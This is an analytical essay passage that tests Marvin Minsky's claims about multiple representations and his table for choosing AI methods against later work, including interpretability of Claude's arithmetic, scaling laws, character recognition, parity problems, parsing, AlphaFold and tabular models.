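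Even the 2025 result does not quite refute Minsky. His lists of representations from 1990 and 1992 both include natural language and neural networks, so a model that works out a proof in written English uses two kinds, even though its developers never set out to combine them. If that is enough to satisfy his claim, the claim gives an engineer almost no guidance.

### Two ways to add

The number 12 is opaque by itself, but a network stores an idea as a pattern across thousands of numbers, and researchers have begun to work out what some of these patterns do. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how their company's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a more readable approximation of the network, followed the signals that led to the answer, and altered some of those signals in the original model to check that the output changed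 as expected.

They found two parallel paths. One estimates that the answer is in the low nineties. The other works out only the last digit, which is 5 because the numbers being added end in 6 and 9. Neither path is enough to give the answer, but together they leave only 95.

The network developed this division of labour on its own during training. It resembles Minsky's picture of a rough method and an exact one that make up for each other's weaknesses. The part that handles 6 and 9 is also active in very different settings, such as a list of references where the model must predict a journal's year from its volume number. So the network can apply a piece of knowledge outside plain arithmetic, something Minsky doubted numerical representations would allow.

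The same experiment supports Minsky's point about opacity. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The part of the network that produced the explanation evidently had no access to the part that did the sum. Minsky suspected that human brains have the same problem, and that people explain their own thinking by guessing, as an outside observer would. The evidence is limited because Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the requests they tried.

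It is debatable whether the two paths are two kinds of representation. Both consist of numerical signals in one network, which would be a single kind on Minsky's lists. But in 1990 he also recommended that researchers design networks "that can learn various ways to represent knowledge", and this one did. His claim holds up best if it refers to representations that a network learns for itself. Even then, the evidence is one successful network that has several, and no one has shown that every versatile machine needs them.

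The evidence on combining tools supports a narrower claim, that search, code and proof checkers make a network more accurate or its results easier to trust. They are well worth having for some jobs, but a language model is already versatile without them. No versatile machine has been built from hand-designed representations.

### How programs came to cooperate

AlphaProof is a counterexample to Minsky's claim that programs need common sense to cooperate. Its network works with Lean, which has no common sense, because both use the same formal language and engineers set up the exchange beforehand.

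Much of today's cooperation is of this planned kind. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard format in which a program can list the actions it offers and a language model can request them. OpenAI and Google later adopted it. A calendar program connected in this way receives a request in the right format and returns an answer without understanding what a meeting is.

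The model needs common sense to decide which of the listed actions, described in plain English, would help with what the user wants. If someone asks whether they can fit in a haircut on Friday, the model has to infer that the calendar is relevant although nobody mentioned it. Minsky was right that unplanned cooperation between programs requires such knowledge, but wrong to think that every program would need it, because one program that has it can use many that don't.

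The older alternative was a blackboard system, in which programs of different kinds read from and write to a shared store. Singh wrote that nobody had made this work with even hundreds of programs, partly because most of them could not interpret each other's representations. The St. Thomas group had considered getting around this problem by letting the parts of their system exchange messages in simplified English. They thought the idea was radical, but language models have since made it ordinary.

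### A curve instead of a theory

In the 1990 paper, Minsky proposed biology rather than physics as the model for AI. He wrote that a brain consists of thousands of specialized parts that evolution accumulated over hundreds of millions of years, and that no small set of principles will explain it.

The nearest thing AI has to a law of physics is the scaling law. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how a model's error in predicting text falls as the model grows. If N is the number of adjustable connection strengths and there is plenty of text to train on, the error L follows a simple formula:

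L = (N₀ / N)^0.076

Here N₀ is a constant that the researchers fitted to their measurements. A model ten times larger has an error about 16% lower, because 10 to the power of −0.076 is about 0.84. Similar curves hold for the amount of text and the amount of computation, in some cases over a more than ten-million-fold range. These results count against Minsky's expectation that large, uniform networks would stop improving, but they don't strictly refute it, because he hedged about the networks' size.

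But the formula is not the sort of theory he had in mind. It predicts a model's average error, but not what the model will know, how it will represent that knowledge or whether it will be able to add. It is also less settled than a law of physics. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers following the earlier results had been making their models too big and training them on too little text. Their own model, with 70 billion connection strengths, outperformed one with 280 billion.

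Minsky's claim that AI would have no simple unified theory therefore still holds, but he did not foresee how far researchers could get without one. They have a simple method for producing a capable network, but they then have to study the result much as biologists study an animal, tracing one small mechanism at a time. This is why Lindsey and colleagues put "biology" in their title.

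## Does Minsky's table pick the right method for a problem?

Minsky's table suggests a method based on how many causes a problem has and how large their effects are. It is a useful starting point but unreliable, mainly because it leaves out how the causes interact. It was wrong about parsing sentences and partly right about predicting protein shapes, and it gives no clear answer for ordinary tabular data.

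### The nine cells

In the 1992 essay Minsky filled the cells like this:

| Size of each effect | Few causes | Moderate number | Many causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Trivial; table lookup | Analytic, linear, statistical | Neural-connectionist; fuzzy |
| Middling | Logic | Heuristic-symbolic ("classical AI") | Commonsense knowledge-based; analogy-based |
| Large | Rule-based; symbolic | Case-based; explanation-based | Intractable (reformulate) |

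"Connectionist" was a common word for neural networks. Fuzzy logic allows a statement to be partly true. A heuristic program searches possible solutions, using rules of thumb to skip the unpromising ones. Case-based reasoning adapts the solution of a similar past problem. Explanation-based reasoning works out why one solution succeeded and turns the explanation into a general rule.

The essay's text doesn't quite match its table. In the text, Minsky recommended statistics for many causes with small effects, but the table lists statistics one column to the left of that position. He recommended logic for a few causes with large effects, but the table lists it one row up. Semantic networks, which he placed "between those extremes", are not in the table at all. He evidently didn't mean the borders to be exact.

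In his 2000 article, Minsky used a bed to explain two of the corners. Millions of tiny fibres support a person lying on a soft bed, and the sleeper would never notice if one vanished. This support has many causes with small effects, so it suits statistics or a neural network. The bed stands on four strong legs, and losing any one would have a very large effect. Logic suits this kind of problem, where a few causes have large effects. Problems in the third corner, with few causes and small effects, are easy because a program can try every possibility or recall the answer. Problems in the fourth, with many causes and large effects, can rarely be solved by any method.

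The bed also shows that the two measurements are not independent. If the bed had a hundred strong legs, it would hardly sag when one broke. Each leg would be just as strong, but it would matter less because there were more of them.

Minsky changed the labels in 2000 but kept the idea. He dropped explanation-based methods and added traditional computing, qualitative reasoning and "society of mind", his own theory of many cooperating agents. "Reformulate" became "Find better representation!" He also warned that statistics and neural networks are likely to break down when different kinds of causes interact in ways that are hard to predict, and that logic can require an exponentially growing search when a problem takes many steps.

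The same labels appear in *The St Thomas Common Sense Symposium* (2004), which Minsky wrote with Push Singh and Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham. But they expanded the table's role, suggesting that a machine facing a social problem might consult it, decide to reason from past cases, and retrieve a collection of remembered social episodes.

### How Toshiba's machines read letters

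The 1992 essay names one company's technique, Toshiba's multiple similarity method. According to Fukui's *Subspace Methods* (2020), the Japanese researcher Taizo Iijima developed it around 1970, and another researcher, Watanabe, independently reached much the same idea.

An image 50 pixels wide and 50 high is a list of 2,500 numbers, which a program can treat as an arrow in a space of 2,500 dimensions. Arrows for different specimens of the letter A point in similar directions. From many specimens, the program works out a small set of standard patterns, roughly a typical A and the main ways in which other As differ from it. All the images that it can make by mixing these patterns form the letter's subspace. To read a new character, the program measures the angle θ between the new arrow and each letter's subspace:

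S = cos²θ = [(p·φ₁)² + (p·φ₂)² + … + (p·φ_d)²] / ‖p‖²

Here p is the new image, ‖p‖ is the length of its arrow, and φ₁ to φ_d are the letter's d standard patterns, scaled to length 1 and at right angles to one another. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding the results. S is 1 if the image is an exact mixture of the letter's patterns and 0 if it is at right angles to all of them. The program chooses the letter with the highest S, or rejects the character if even that score is too low.

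The method tolerates some variation in handwriting, but a US patent, *Apparatus and method for recognizing unknown patterns*, describes the method as handling only a limited range of distortions. Fukui points out another weakness. The program builds each letter's subspace separately, so nothing in the training pushes similar letters apart.

Toshiba and a government laboratory used the method in a 1971 machine that read 2,000 printed characters a second. According to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *OCR ASPET/71*, the method needed so much calculation that the engineers used parallel analogue circuits, which were too unstable for commercial products. Toshiba later sold the first commercial reader of handwritten kanji, the Chinese characters used in Japanese. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *OCR-V595* describes how this machine sorted characters into rough groups, then combined multiple similarity with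 a comparison of outlines and a database of words to correct misread characters.

The kanji reader illustrates Minsky's advice to combine methods, but it is harder to place in his table. He put multiple similarity between the extremes. Yet a scanned character has thousands of pixels that each matter a little, so reading one seems to belong in the corner with neural networks. The 2004 article placed a very similar task in that corner, distinguishing a patch of skin from a piece of cloud by adding up evidence from the pixels.

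### Odd or even

Minsky never said how to measure the size of an effect. One way, which is not his, is to ask how often changing a single cause would change the answer. The following example is not his either. Toss 1,001 fair coins and ask whether most of them are heads. Turning over one coin changes the answer only if the other 1,000 are split evenly, and the chance of this is:

C(1000, 500) / 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.025, or about 2.5%

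C(1000, 500) is the number of ways to choose 500 coins out of 1,000. This problem has many causes, each with a small effect, and adding up the evidence solves it, as Minsky would have expected.

The next question is whether the number of heads is odd. Turning over any one coin always changes the answer, so there are 1,001 causes, each with an effect of 100%. According to the table this is intractable, but a child could do it by starting with the word "even" and going along the row, switching between "even" and "odd" at every head.

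This reformulates a problem with 1,001 strong causes as a series of small problems with two causes each, the current word and the next coin, and a simple rule solves every one of them. Singh explained reformulation as finding new ways to describe knowledge you already have, and the child has learned nothing new about the coins. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert proved that a simple kind of neural network cannot solve the odd-or-even problem unless at least one of the network's parts is connected to every input.

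Whether a problem is intractable can therefore depend on how someone describes it. The table's only help for students who need a better description is the word "reformulate", and they no longer need the table once they have found one.

The coins also show that Minsky left out how causes combine. In the majority vote the causes add up, but in the odd-or-even problem the effect of each coin depends on all the others. Suppose that 20 yes-or-no facts about a patient determine the risk of a disease. If their effects add up, a program needs a starting value and 20 weights, one for each fact. If they interact freely, every combination may carry a different risk, and the program needs 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries. Records of a few hundred patients might be enough to estimate the weights, but even a million patients could not cover all the combinations. Minsky's table does not distinguish these two problems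 if the average effects are similar.

Minsky's warning in 2000 shows that he knew interactions mattered, but he never added them to the table. Their absence also makes one of the 2004 examples confusing. Minsky, Singh and Sloman recommended logic for checking that a computer program is correct, on the grounds that such problems have relatively few causes in an intricate arrangement. But a large program has millions of bits, and they noted that changing just one can completely change what the program does. Judged by the number of causes and the size of their effects, program checking belongs in the table's intractable corner. Logic works because the parts of a program interact according to exact, known rules, which is also why Lean can check a long proof.

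### Sentences, proteins and spreadsheets

Parsing a sentence means working out its grammatical structure. In "She ate the pasta with a fork", the last three words describe the eating, but in "She ate the pasta with a creamy sauce", the last four describe the pasta. Programmers long relied on grammars written by hand. David Magerman, in *Statistical Decision-Tree Models for Parsing* (1995), instead trained a program on sentences that people had parsed, and it did significantly better than IBM's hand-written grammar for computer manuals. He presented it at an MIT conference about two weeks before the date on the revised copy of Minsky's essay. By 2018, the neural network in Nikita Kitaev and Dan Klein's *Constituency Parsing with a Self-Attentive Encoder* scored about 95 out of 100 on a standard test of newspaper sentences.

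Minsky, Singh and Sloman conceded in 2004 that statistics had succeeded where rules had been the norm, citing parsing as their example. The table therefore failed this test by Minsky's own account. Parsing may always have depended on many weak clues, and so belonged with statistics from the start, but researchers learned this from the success of the statistical programs, and a table for choosing methods has to identify the right one beforehand.

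Protein folding is a better example for Minsky. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and amino acids far apart on the chain can pull on each other. Folding therefore looks like a problem with many strong, interacting causes. Even if each of 100 links could take only three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes.

DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting the shape of a single protein in 2020. In that year's CASP, a contest to predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published, its median error was about 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), compared with 2.8 for the next best method. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) describes how it works. The network compares a protein with its relatives in other species. If two positions on the chain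 tend to change together during evolution, they are probably close together in the folded protein, because a change in one has to suit the other. AlphaFold therefore estimates how each pair of positions is related, and a chain of 100 positions has only 4,950 pairs. It uses these estimates to construct the shape without trying all the possibilities or simulating the folding.

The table was partly right about this problem, but mostly about its difficulty. Minsky's advice to reformulate was sound, and he added in the text that learning and analogy might help. But he could not say which reformulation to try, and the successful method was a neural network, which he had placed at the opposite end of the column. It is also debatable whether the problem belongs in the intractable corner, since replacing one amino acid often leaves a protein's shape almost unchanged.

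The most common prediction problem in business probably uses data from a spreadsheet, such as one with a row for each customer and a column for each thing known about them. Boosted trees have been the usual choice for years. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the customer is over 40, and ends in a prediction. Boosting sums the predictions of hundreds of small trees, each trained to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. Each tree is a set of rules, which Minsky put in the bottom left of his table, but the sum of hundreds of small corrections is closer to the methods at the top.

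Researchers disagree about whether boosted trees are still best. Hollmann and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained a neural network on millions of artificial tables. On real tables with up to 10,000 rows, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest rival methods that had been tuned for four hours. Erickson and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, compared methods on 51 datasets and found that boosted trees were still strong, other neural networks had caught up when given enough time, and pretrained networks like Hollmann's did best on small tables. Combining different kinds of model gave even better results.

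The table is too vague to settle this case. Nobody knows how many of a spreadsheet's columns matter, or how much, until they have analysed it, and by then they have usually tried several methods. The ranking also depended on the number of rows and the time available for tuning, both of which Minsky's table omits. But the success of combined models supports his broader view that different methods can make up for one another's faults.

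### A first draft

It may be unfair to judge the table as a set of predictions, because Minsky offered it as a teaching aid. In 2000 he wrote that methods that could generate new representations would eventually have to replace it. The caption in the 2004 article called it "just a first draft of one idea" and said readers might not find its axes sensible. The table works quite well as a classroom exercise, because a student has to examine the problem before choosing a tool. But the 2004 article proposed that a machine use it to choose its own way of thinking, which would require something much more precise.

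Sloman (1978) found a more modest use for it in the online edition of his book *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy*. In February 2016, two weeks after Minsky's death, he added to a note on how children learn about numbers that the paper on causal diversity "is also relevant". The note distinguishes learning by association from understanding structure. Association may help a child learn the number words in order, but it doesn't explain how the child comes to see that seven plus five must be twelve, or that counting things in a different order can't change the total. Sloman thought a complete mind needs both abilities. His distinction is close to the one missing from Minsky's table, between causes that merely add up and causes whose arrangement matters.
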